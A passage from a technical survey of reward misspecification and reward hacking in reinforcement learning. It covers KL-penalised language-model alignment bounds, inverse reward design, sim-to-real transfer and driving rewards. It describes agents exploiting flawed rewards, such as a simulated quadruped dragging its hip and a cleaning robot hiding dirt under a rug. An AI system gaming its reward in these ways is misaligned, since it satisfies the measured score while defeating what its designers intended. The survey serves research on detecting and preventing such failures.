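| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

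The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in every task. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about 11%. The best behaviour in the pandemic task was presumably far from the base policy, and the penalty rules out such behaviour even when it is good.

Choosing the best penalty strength and calculating r both require the true reward. A designer can estimate r by carefully scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is much easier than scoring everything an agent might do. But the estimate is sensitive to rare states. If the sample misses the glare, r comes out as 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

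*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact effect of reward errors for language models with a KL penalty. The optimal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the reward is divided by λ inside an exponential, the effect of an error grows rapidly as λ falls.

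Suppose a flawed answer has a probability of 0.001 and a true reward of 0, but a designed reward of 1. All other answers have a true and designed reward of 0.5. The average error is again 0.001. At λ = 0.5, the trained model gives the flawed answer 0.3% of the time. This rises to 13% at λ = 0.1 and 96% at λ = 0.05.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed λ and bounded rewards, the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under the original model. Average error gives a guarantee here because the penalty limits how often the model can give rare answers. The constant grows as λ falls, which weakens the guarantee. They also show that averaging n reward models reduces the loss in proportion to 1/√n, provided the models' errors average to zero. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, such as overrating long answers.

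Limiting how hard the agent optimises has a similar effect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information a designed reward contains about the true one. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward over outcomes produces catastrophic results unless the designed reward contains an impractically large amount of this information. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and gives valuable results. The uniform bound is consistent with this, because the more states an agent can reach and remain in, the more states its reward has to be right in.

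## What testing in the simplified model cannot reveal about a reward

A designer can look for wrong predictions and small reward errors by comparing the model with the true environment in situations that occur in both. But a reward can also be wrong about something that never happens in the model, and testing in the model cannot reveal that mistake.

Alice, the engineer whose robot met lava after deployment, had this problem. Suppose her reward gives the robot a penalty of 1 for each road tile and 3 for each grass tile. Her test map has no lava, so she never sets a penalty for it, and the program leaves it at 0. On that map the robot can reach its target over seven road tiles, or by a short cut of three road tiles and two grass tiles. The total penalty is 7 for the road and 9 for the short cut, so the robot keeps to the road, as Alice wanted. In deployment it has to choose between eight road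 tiles and a short cut of three road tiles and two lava tiles. The total penalty is now 8 for the road and only 3 for the short cut, so the robot drives into the lava.

If each lava tile carried a penalty of L, the short cut's total penalty would be 3 + 2L, and any L above 2.5 would have kept the robot on the road. But L = 0 and L = 1,000 give the same route and the same score on the test map, so repeating the test would not reveal the difference.

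The test also reveals little about the right penalty for grass. On that map, the robot prefers the road whenever the penalty for grass is more than 2 per tile. If the grass is really a flower bed with a true penalty of 30 per tile, Alice's penalty of 3 still passes the test, and in deployment the robot will cross a tile of flowers to save four tiles of road.

### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

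Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. Its results on which rewards are consistent with that behaviour also apply to Alice, because a passed test gives her similar evidence. She has watched some behaviour and judged it to be the best, so she knows only that her reward and the true one both make it optimal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that share a given set of optimal actions in one environment. By their theorem, every such reward can be built by choosing any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state s. Each optimal action then gets the reward Ψ(s) − γ E[Ψ(s′)], where E averages over the next states s′ for that action. Every other action can get any reward below the same expression computed for its own next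 states. With 1,000 states, four actions and one optimal action per state, 1,000 values can be chosen freely, and the other 3,000 rewards only have to stay below their upper limits.

Even someone who has seen the best actions in every state cannot fully determine the reward. An observer who sees only the agent's runs learns even less, because the reward can take almost any value in states that the optimal policy never visits, as long as it doesn't make a detour into them worthwhile.

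This freedom does no harm in the model itself, since all these rewards have the same optimal policies there. But they can have different optimal policies when the transitions change. Suppose a robot can reach an upper floor by lift or by stairs. The true reward is 10 on arrival and −1.5 for climbing, so at γ = 0.95 the lift is worth 9.5 and the stairs 8. Another reward gives 9.5 for entering the lift, 8 for taking the stairs, and nothing on arrival. Taking the lift is optimal under both rewards. If the lift goes only to the basement, taking the stairs is optimal under the true reward, but a robot optimising the other reward still takes the lift.

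The problem is worse if the reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability in the model, and the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 101 for one room and −99 for the other has the same average, so the optimal policies in the model are the same. If the true probability of the first room is 51%, the average becomes 3, and at 60% it becomes 21. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any target averages, some reward of this kind has the right averages in the model and the target averages in the true environment, for every state and action whose transitions differ between the two. This result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, but the lift example does.

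Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the observer more to work with. Their expert receives a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, and so takes every action with some probability. The probabilities show how much worse each action is, whereas an ordinary optimal policy shows only which action is best. Even so, the rewards that fit the expert's policy π in one environment are

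R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every possible choice of the values v, where λ is the strength of the bonus. Counting explains why. With 1,000 states and four actions, the reward consists of 4,000 numbers. The four probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only 3,000 independent facts, and one number per state stays free. The terms with v are potential-based shaping, averaged over the next states of this particular environment. They are harmless there, but they need not cancel anywhere else, as with the robot that pushed the locked door.

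### When several environments narrow the set

In the building with the broken lift, the expert would take the stairs, and seeing this would settle the question. A second environment helps separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, provided their transitions or discount factors differ enough. The constant doesn't affect behaviour.

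*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments are not different enough to identify the true reward. This happens if a non-trivial potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward. The new reward then fits both experts, and nobody can tell it from the true one. Such a coincidence is unlikely when there are several actions with varied effects, because there is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state.

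An exact condition gives little assurance when data are finite, though. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct two environments that satisfy the condition but are still nearly useless. Both have two states and two actions, γ is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, their only effect is that one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The exact condition holds for any β above zero.

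The true reward with its sign reversed explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. If β is 0.01, the expert picks the relevant action about 49.8% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 50.2%. An observer would need about 200,000 choices in that state before the deviation from an even split exceeded two standard errors. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave it. An agent that starts there and always takes the best action under the reward it learned receives a total true reward of 10 if it learned the true reward, but only 5.3 if it learned the reversed one.

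Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour unchanged form a flat subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. If the two subspaces nearly coincide, some harmful change is nearly invisible in both environments. Let θ be the smallest angle between them once the constant shifts they always share are set aside, and let ε be the most that either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions,

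value loss ≤ ε / (C sin²(θ/2))

where the loss includes the randomness bonus. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. The constant C can be tiny. With the usual entropy bonus, one of the factors that multiply ε is the number of actions raised to the power of the effective horizon, which for four actions and γ = 0.95 is 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

A companion theorem shows that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to environments whose subspaces are close to the original environment's. This is some reassurance for a designer whose simulator is only slightly wrong.

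One experiment on the two-expert case used a grid where the wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. The wind pushed the agent an extra step with a probability between 1% and 100%. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, which brought the learned reward closer to the true one. The learned reward also transferred better to a grid with south wind and to a windless grid with the actions relabelled.

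None of this helps with lava that is missing from every test map. The theorem assumes that, in each environment, every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

### Inverse reward design: treating the reward as evidence

If Alice can't remove the ambiguity, the robot can at least take it into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this by asking which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write the reward the robot received.

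They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces truly good behaviour in the environment where she tests it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of road tiles and the number of grass tiles on a route. Write w for the true weights, ŵ for the designed ones, and φ(ŵ) for the average feature counts when the robot optimises ŵ on the test map. Then

P(ŵ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(ŵ))

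where β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

P(w) is what the robot believed beforehand. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written, so the result depends on how good the robot's behaviour was compared with the alternatives.

Suppose that β is 1 and that, on Alice's test map, half the rewards she might have written send the robot along the road and half along the short cut. If grass truly costs 3, the road costs 7 and the short cut costs 9, so the probability that she writes a reward favouring the road is e⁻⁷/(e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁹), or 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.27 for a true cost of 1.5 and almost exactly 1 for a true cost of 30. If the robot started with equal odds on the three costs, it now assigns probabilities of 0.13 to 1.5, 0.41 to 3 and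 0.47 to 30, so it considers 30 slightly more likely than the cost of 3 it received.

No route on the test map contains lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero in every exponential, and the data don't change the robot's beliefs about that weight. The method is meant to make the robot more confident about terrain that Alice tested and leave it unsure about the rest.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem for another reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of rewards, plans with each of them on the test map, and sums over the sample. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over routes. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the designed reward produces on the test map. β is larger when the robot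 treats its designer as more reliable.

The robot then needs a way to act on its uncertainty, and maximising expected reward is not enough. Suppose it considers any penalty between −10 and 10 equally plausible for an unfamiliar terrain, where a negative penalty is a gain. The average is 0, so the robot still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample rewards from the robot's beliefs and choose the route with the best worst-case score across the sample. At a penalty of 10 per lava tile, the short cut's total penalty is 23 and the road's is 8, so the robot takes the road.

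The planner can define the worst case as the single sampled reward that is worst for the whole route, or it can choose the worst sampled reward separately at each step. The step-by-step version was much more robust in a preliminary comparison, probably because a single sampled reward is unlikely to assign a low value to every terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for scores. If the reference is one of the options, that option always scores 0, and the robot picks it unless another is at least as good under every sampled reward. The reference that worked best was the average features of the behaviour on the test map, which makes familiar behaviour the default.

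### What the Lavaland experiments tested

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava, with the dirt and grass reduced in proportion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots using inverse reward design, with each of the two approximations, against a robot that took the designed reward literally. They counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

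In the easiest condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed on every training map, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that takes its reward literally may drive into lava if that reward relies on the second sensor. A robot using inverse reward design treats both sensors as equally plausible guides and heads for a cell that both identify as the target. In both conditions, the robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal one.

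The harder conditions had no feature for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, with intended rewards of −0.2, 0.1 and 1. The results were almost as good as with explicit features, because many linear rewards fit the three known terrains and some heavily penalise numbers like those from lava.

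In the other version, a classifier labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse. A route crosses many cells, so the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

### Where inverse reward design is weak

The designed rewards in these experiments were either random or fixed in advance. No person wrote one, so the experiments don't test the assumption about how designers choose rewards. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked for a realistic problem with a reward written by a human, and another asked where the prior P(w) should come from. The second question matters a lot for lava, because the prior is the robot's only information about it. If the prior rules out penalties above 2.5, the robot takes the short cut even when it plans for the worst case.

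The designer model also treats mistakes as random and independent. A real designer may have a systematic bias, such as always underrating damage she doesn't have to pay for, and the inference then treats this bias as evidence about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such biases, and studies with human designers, as future work.

The method is limited to small problems because planning with many candidate rewards before the robot can act takes a lot of computation. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar terrain, whether that is lava or a pot of gold, so the robot might hardly move in a true environment full of harmless novelties. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask the designer about such cases.

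Finally, the true reward has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would express the right preferences. Similarly, if lava and road gave the robot identical readings, every candidate reward would score them alike, and worst-case planning could not distinguish the two routes by their tiles.

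### Searching for environments where the reward fails

Engineers usually revise a reward each time they come across a case where it works badly. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) use the robot's uncertainty to search for such cases during development. Their program shows the designer one case at a time and prompts them to revise the reward.

The program updates its beliefs about the true reward with the same designer model as inverse reward design. It then chooses the environment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose it has four equally likely candidates for the lava penalty: 0, 2, 4 and 20. A map without lava gives no information about the penalty. On the map with the eight-tile road, the short cut is better if the penalty is 0 or 2, and the road is better if it is 4 or 20, so a correct answer from the designer halves the possibilities, which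 is one bit of information. If the detour were 30 tiles long, it would be better only with a penalty of 20, and the expected gain would be 0.81 bits.

The designer can respond with one reward that works in every environment so far, or with a reward for the new environment alone, which earlier work found easier. If she adds a feature because of the new environment, the program recomputes its beliefs from all her previous rewards.

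He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, with two other cars and two traffic cones in the way. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as progress and distance to other cars. The program could propose cases from about 274,000 layouts. He and Dragan compared its choices with random ones and with those of a rule that picked the most crowded layouts. With simulated designers, a known true reward and nine rounds of revision, the program's choices led to significantly lower regret than either alternative, for both kinds of reply.

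They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts revised rewards over four rounds, with each of the three ways of choosing layouts and three random seeds, which gave 36 reward designs. No true reward was available, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or driving too slowly. Rewards designed with the program's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the proposals that the experts rated most clearly as edge cases broke none of the rules. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations, which is common in industry, would have overlooked these proposals.

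Each proposal required comparing 64 layouts under 500 candidate rewards, which meant solving 32,000 planning problems. This took about four minutes because the program could plan for hundreds of cars at once. Solving the problems one by one at the reported speed would have taken about three and a half hours, and many simulators don't allow planning in batches.

The program can only propose environments from the set it is given, so lava cannot appear in a proposal unless somebody has put it in the generator. In the experiment, the development and deployment layouts differed in where the cars and cones stood, but neither set contained a new kind of object. The results therefore show that the search finds awkward arrangements of familiar objects. He and Dragan warn that deployment conditions unlike anything in the development set can still cause failures.

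### Recent successors

Some later work accepts the ambiguity and changes how the learner responds to it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) selects a reward robust to the ambiguity the data leave. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the agent's learning updates where the designed reward is likely to be far from the true one. It aims to reduce the average gap between the two rewards over the states and actions the trained policy visits, which avoids the problem with averages over test data. Because that gap depends on the unknown true reward, the method needs a good estimate of where the designed reward is doubtful.

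In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose environments as He and Dragan do, but ask for a demonstration instead of a reward. Their method first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

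They tested it on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. In each run, the learner had ten training environments and 100 demonstrations, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest value loss across the new environments, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments differed strongly, while the "mixed" sets also contained near-duplicates.

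| How the learner used the training environments | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment, from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling for a third of the budget, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier selection method by Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
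| One environment only, copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Careful selection matters most in the mixed sets, where cycling wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The selective method did best without the initial cycling, although its theoretical guarantee requires it. With a single training environment, the learned reward transferred worse than copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward is no advantage if the data come from one environment.

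In a second test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with three goals. When it selected mazes from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that the non-goal cells all have the same reward. A designer who discards test maps because the robot can't succeed on them may lose useful evidence.

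Villin and colleagues also bound the loss in an environment outside the training set by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward that no training environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not change it. For Alice's robot, more runs on road and grass reduce only the first term. The penalty for lava contributes to the second, which she can reduce only by adding a map with lava on it.

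## Results when such rewards were used outside the model they were designed on

Engineers regularly write a reward for a simulated robot or a learned model of a game, train an agent there, and then run the agent on real hardware or in the actual game. The most useful reports score the same policy in both places. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) defines the sim-to-real gap as the score in simulation minus the score in the real environment. It traces the gap to differences in what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the environment responds, and what the reward measures.

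This gap differs from the value loss, since a policy that does equally badly in simulation and reality has no gap but a large value loss. Nobody knows the best possible policy for a real robot, so researchers can only compare a policy with the best one tried, which gives a lower limit on the loss. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, points out that total reward is informative only if the reward is consistent across simulation and reality. Many studies therefore report speeds or success rates instead.

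The published cases are a selected sample, since projects that fail on the robot often go unpublished. Few papers measure the transition error or the reward error, and even fewer check whether a theorem's conditions hold. For robots, the simulation lemma would rarely help even if they did. A typical physics simulator predicts one exact next state, so if the real joint angle differs by a thousandth of a degree, the total variation distance between prediction and reality is 1. Nearly every robot simulator therefore has the maximum error by this measure, and the theorem doesn't cover successful transfers, just as it didn't cover LINEK.

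### Robots that trained in simulation

Eureka, a program from 2023, uses a language model to write reward functions as code. It trains a simulated robot with each candidate, passes the scores back to the language model, and prompts it for better versions. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, which had to run at 2 m/s along a five-metre track. They compared two rewards that GPT-4 wrote. The instructions for the first specified only the target speed, while those for the second also specified a level torso at a height of 34 cm, smooth leg movements, and joints within their limits.

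*RESET* (2026) describes a system that writes robot programs and improves them over 2 to 8 rounds of simulated trials, with success in a trial serving as the reward. The researchers then ran the finished programs on four real robots, with ten trials per task.

| Task and robot | In simulation | On the robot | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, speed instruction only | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s | The gait works only in the simulator |
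| Running, with safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s | Errors in the simulated physics |
| Balancing on a yoga ball | 10.7 s | 15.4 s | The simulation was deliberately hard |
| Eight tasks, xTrainer | 97% | 91% | Small mismatches |
| Eight tasks, dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% | Small mismatches |
| Eight tasks, ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% | Small mismatches |
| Four tasks, Unitree G1 humanoid | 84% | 33% | Unclear |

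The two running policies were trained in the same simulator, but only one depended heavily on the errors in its physics. The first policy was rewarded for speed, with small penalties for jerky actions and body rotation. In simulation, the robot earned this reward by dragging its hip and three of its feet along the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line. This policy had ranked above the other in simulation, so a designer who trusted that ranking would have chosen the one that couldn't move on the real track.

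When given the safety instructions, GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplies five terms together, so a bad value for any one of them reduces the whole reward. A torso 20 cm too low, for example, cuts it to 37%. Torso height doesn't matter in itself, but the extra terms probably help because they keep the policy close to ordinary running, where the simulator is more accurate, much as the χ² penalty keeps an agent close to a trusted policy. A designed reward that differs from the true one can therefore lead to better real behaviour than the true one would when the policy is trained in a faulty model.

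The second policy still lost speed on the robot. Ma and colleagues recovered most of it with domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training. They trained 16 policies, each with a different set of ranges, and the average real speed rose from 1.21 m/s without randomisation to 1.66 m/s. The best policy reached 1.83 m/s, so the robot could run at least 0.62 m/s faster than it did without randomisation. The gain depended on suitable ranges. When GPT-4 chose them without knowing the conditions in which an earlier policy could still run, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and the average speed was 0.09 m/s.

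The robot stayed on the real yoga ball longer than on the simulated one, even though the real ball was soft and bouncy and the simulated one was rigid. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of physics and disturbances in the simulation. In the lab, a person also held the robot on a horizontal tether, though without lifting it. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports that success rates on other tasks were also often lower in a heavily randomised simulation than on the real robot. A low simulated score is less worrying when the designer has made the simulation harder than reality.

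A reward for a real robot can be simple. Designers of humanoid rewards have often used more than 20 terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used a short list, including terms for following the commanded speed and staying upright, and the researchers then ran the policies on real hardware. Training included rough ground, varied physics and random pushes, which may have made some of the usual extra terms unnecessary.

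For the RESET programs, the researchers rebuilt the layout of each real trial in simulation and ran the same program there. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the ARX LIFT2. The ARX LIFT2 result is the stronger evidence that the simulator predicts real outcomes, because fewer matches would be expected by chance. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, they would still match 89% of the time on the xTrainer, where the success rates were 97% and 91%, but only 66% of the time on the ARX LIFT2, where they were 80% and 76%. The simulator was therefore predicting many of the individual failures on the ARX LIFT2, whose arms have a short reach.

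The humanoid's drop of 51 points is harder to explain. It was the only one of the four robots without a fixed base, so movement of the body is a plausible cause, but the success rates alone can't confirm this. *PhySA* (2026) shows how to narrow down such a cause. In one test, the researchers changed only the physics engine, and the smoothness of a humanoid's movement differed by 2.2%, which was within the noise. In another, they changed both the engine and the robot's body, so they could not attribute the result to either.

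### High scores for unwanted behaviour

Some faults are already present in the simulator but don't show up in the scores. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid and at one point removed the penalty for twisting its waist. The resulting policy scored better than a later, corrected one, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and a fall rate of 2.8% against 5.3%. But its waist stayed twisted to the 45° limit at every step. With no reward term for the waist, any slight advantage from twisting pushes the joint further until it reaches its stop. Bora fixed this by giving the robot a target waist angle and rewarding it for matching that angle.

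In the same project, the robot's arms always stayed still in training, so the policy never had to compensate for them. When an arm was out to the side, the robot fell, with its tilt growing fourfold in two seconds. Other arm positions were missing from training, just as lava was missing from Alice's map, although this test also took place in simulation.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares Eureka-type programs on simulated tasks, and two of the researchers also watched the resulting behaviour. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but both raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was at fault, because hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. In a simulated care task,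 a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The correlation between benchmark scores and the raters' judgements of task completion was 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoids. The researchers suggest that success in the last two groups depends on quantities that are hard to see on video, such as contact force or the exact speed of an awkward gait. If so, an automatic judge that uses the same videos will probably miss them too. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but most people could tell a humanoid that is rocking in place from one that is walking.

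### Whether simulators rank policies correctly

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small four-legged robot for the distance it moved in the required direction, measured by an overhead camera. This reward means the same thing in simulation and on the real robot, which makes the two easier to compare. They trained 2,304 policies in a matching simulator, without domain randomisation, and chose ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly from 13 to 23 cm/s. They then ran each policy on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten made the robot walk in the right direction, but the fastest policy in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the robot.

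This result gives a rough minimum for the simulator's error. Five policies were faster in the real trials than the one that was fastest in simulation. At least one of the five must have ranked sixth or lower in simulation, where it was about 5 cm/s slower than the fastest. Leaving aside noise in the real trials, the simulator's estimate of the difference in speed between those two policies was off by at least 5 cm/s, so its estimate for one of them was off by at least 2.5 cm/s. Choosing the best of 2,304 policies also favours policies that the simulator overestimates, just as planning in a faulty model does. Lupu and colleagues note that picking a policy for hardware is difficult if the simulator can't compare good policies reliably.

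How well rankings transfer from simulation to reality varies between studies of object handling. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compares nine robot models in both settings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure of performance. The drops were largest in tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging up mugs and inserting tubes. However, *DREAM* (2026) reports that a simulation reconstructed from the real scene ranked three kinds of policy correctly on both of its tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations between a learned simulator and reality on four tasks.

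The DREAM simulation gave all the policies lower success rates than they had in reality, but it ranked them in the same order. A simulator that lowers every score by the same amount still identifies the best policy, even though the simulation lemma counts the whole amount as error. However, three kinds of policy are easier to rank than nine, and the learned simulator was tested from starting positions like those in its training data.

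A more important limitation is that the policies in these two comparisons learned by imitation rather than by searching the simulator for high reward, so they had little opportunity to exploit its errors. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, several methods that did optimise in simulation had high simulated success but failed to transfer reliably. A simulator's record with imitation policies is therefore weak evidence about policies trained in it.

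### An agent trained inside a learned world model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft on runs generated by its world model, without practice in the game itself. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to train the world model to predict the screen and the reward model to recognise success at 20 tasks.

In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the actual game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes and was the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and copied human play made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4 also did better with practice in the world model than when it only copied human play, especially on the hardest items.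 The reward and the model were therefore accurate enough for this practice to help in the game, but we can't tell from success rates in the game alone how much performance the agent lost in moving from the model to the game.

Several design choices limited the damage from model errors. People need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond, but the agent's discount factor of 0.997 gave it an effective horizon of 333 actions, or about 17 seconds of play. Separate rewards for the 20 tasks made this short horizon workable, and a fixed sequence of task prompts guided the agent towards the diamond during the test. Training also penalised departures from the policy that copied human play, which kept the agent near situations in the recordings.

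Half of the training clips showed people completing a task. Hafner and colleagues used these clips to teach the agent which actions to copy but, as another precaution, trained the world model's predictions only on an unselected sample. A model that learned mostly from successes would predict success too often, and the agent would then overvalue risky plans.

A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside the world model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, but it still had faults. It could take into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed. Making an iron pickaxe requires materials that the player may have collected minutes earlier, so these faults may partly explain the lower success rates for later items, which are also harder to obtain.

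### Testing a reward on known outcomes

A designer can also test a reward without training an agent, by checking how it ranks outcomes when one is obviously better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this test on published rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards they could evaluate, seven gave the crash a higher score.

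For a finer test, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward than driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a partial trip earns its share of the distance, a crash subtracts c, and a parked car earns 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 0.5 − c, which is better than staying parked if c is below 0.5. For larger penalties, driving earns more than parking if the car covers more than c trip lengths per crash. With ten-kilometre trips and c = 10, that is one crash every 100 km. To lower the limit to one crash per million kilometres, c would have to be 100,000.

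None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the estimated standard of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

The way researchers design such rewards helps explain these results. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A small crash penalty is useful early in training, because an agent that can't yet drive might learn never to move if the penalty is large. But trial and error tests the reward only on the policies and roads that occur in training, so the reward can be badly wrong elsewhere, as Alice's penalty for grass was. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as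 the agent improves.

They analysed the rewards on paper, so their study doesn't show how a car trained on them would behave on a road. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on designing driving rewards.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) applies a similar test to a real robot. People steered the robot through successful and failed attempts at tasks such as picking up a cube, and the researchers checked how often a reward gave the successful attempt the higher score. Rewards that a language model wrote without further guidance did so in about 54% of comparisons, little better than guessing. Rewards that it wrote with guidance from the paper's method did so in about 96.5%.

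This is one of the few direct measurements of reward error on hardware. Because a person controls the robot, simulator errors can't affect the result. However, the recordings contain only successes and failures that a person would produce. These are unlikely to include anything like the Go1's dragging gait, so a reward that passes this test may still be easy to exploit.

### A gridworld with a known reward error

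In an artificial environment, a researcher can compare the designed reward with the exact true reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment with 25 cells, four patches of dirt and a bin. A cleaning robot has 40 steps, in which it can pick up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or hide a patch under a rug. The true reward is the number of patches delivered to the bin. The designed reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so this reward rises by 1 whether the robot picks up a patch or covers it.

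Over 20 random layouts, a scripted robot that covered the dirt with the rug had an average sensor score of 24.0 and a true score of 0. One that carried the dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 in true score. The sensor scores are nearly equal, but a learning agent still has a reason to cover the dirt, because it discounts later rewards and covering a patch is quicker than carrying it to the bin. If a delivery takes six extra steps, then at γ = 0.95 each delivery reduces the value of all later rewards by about a quarter.

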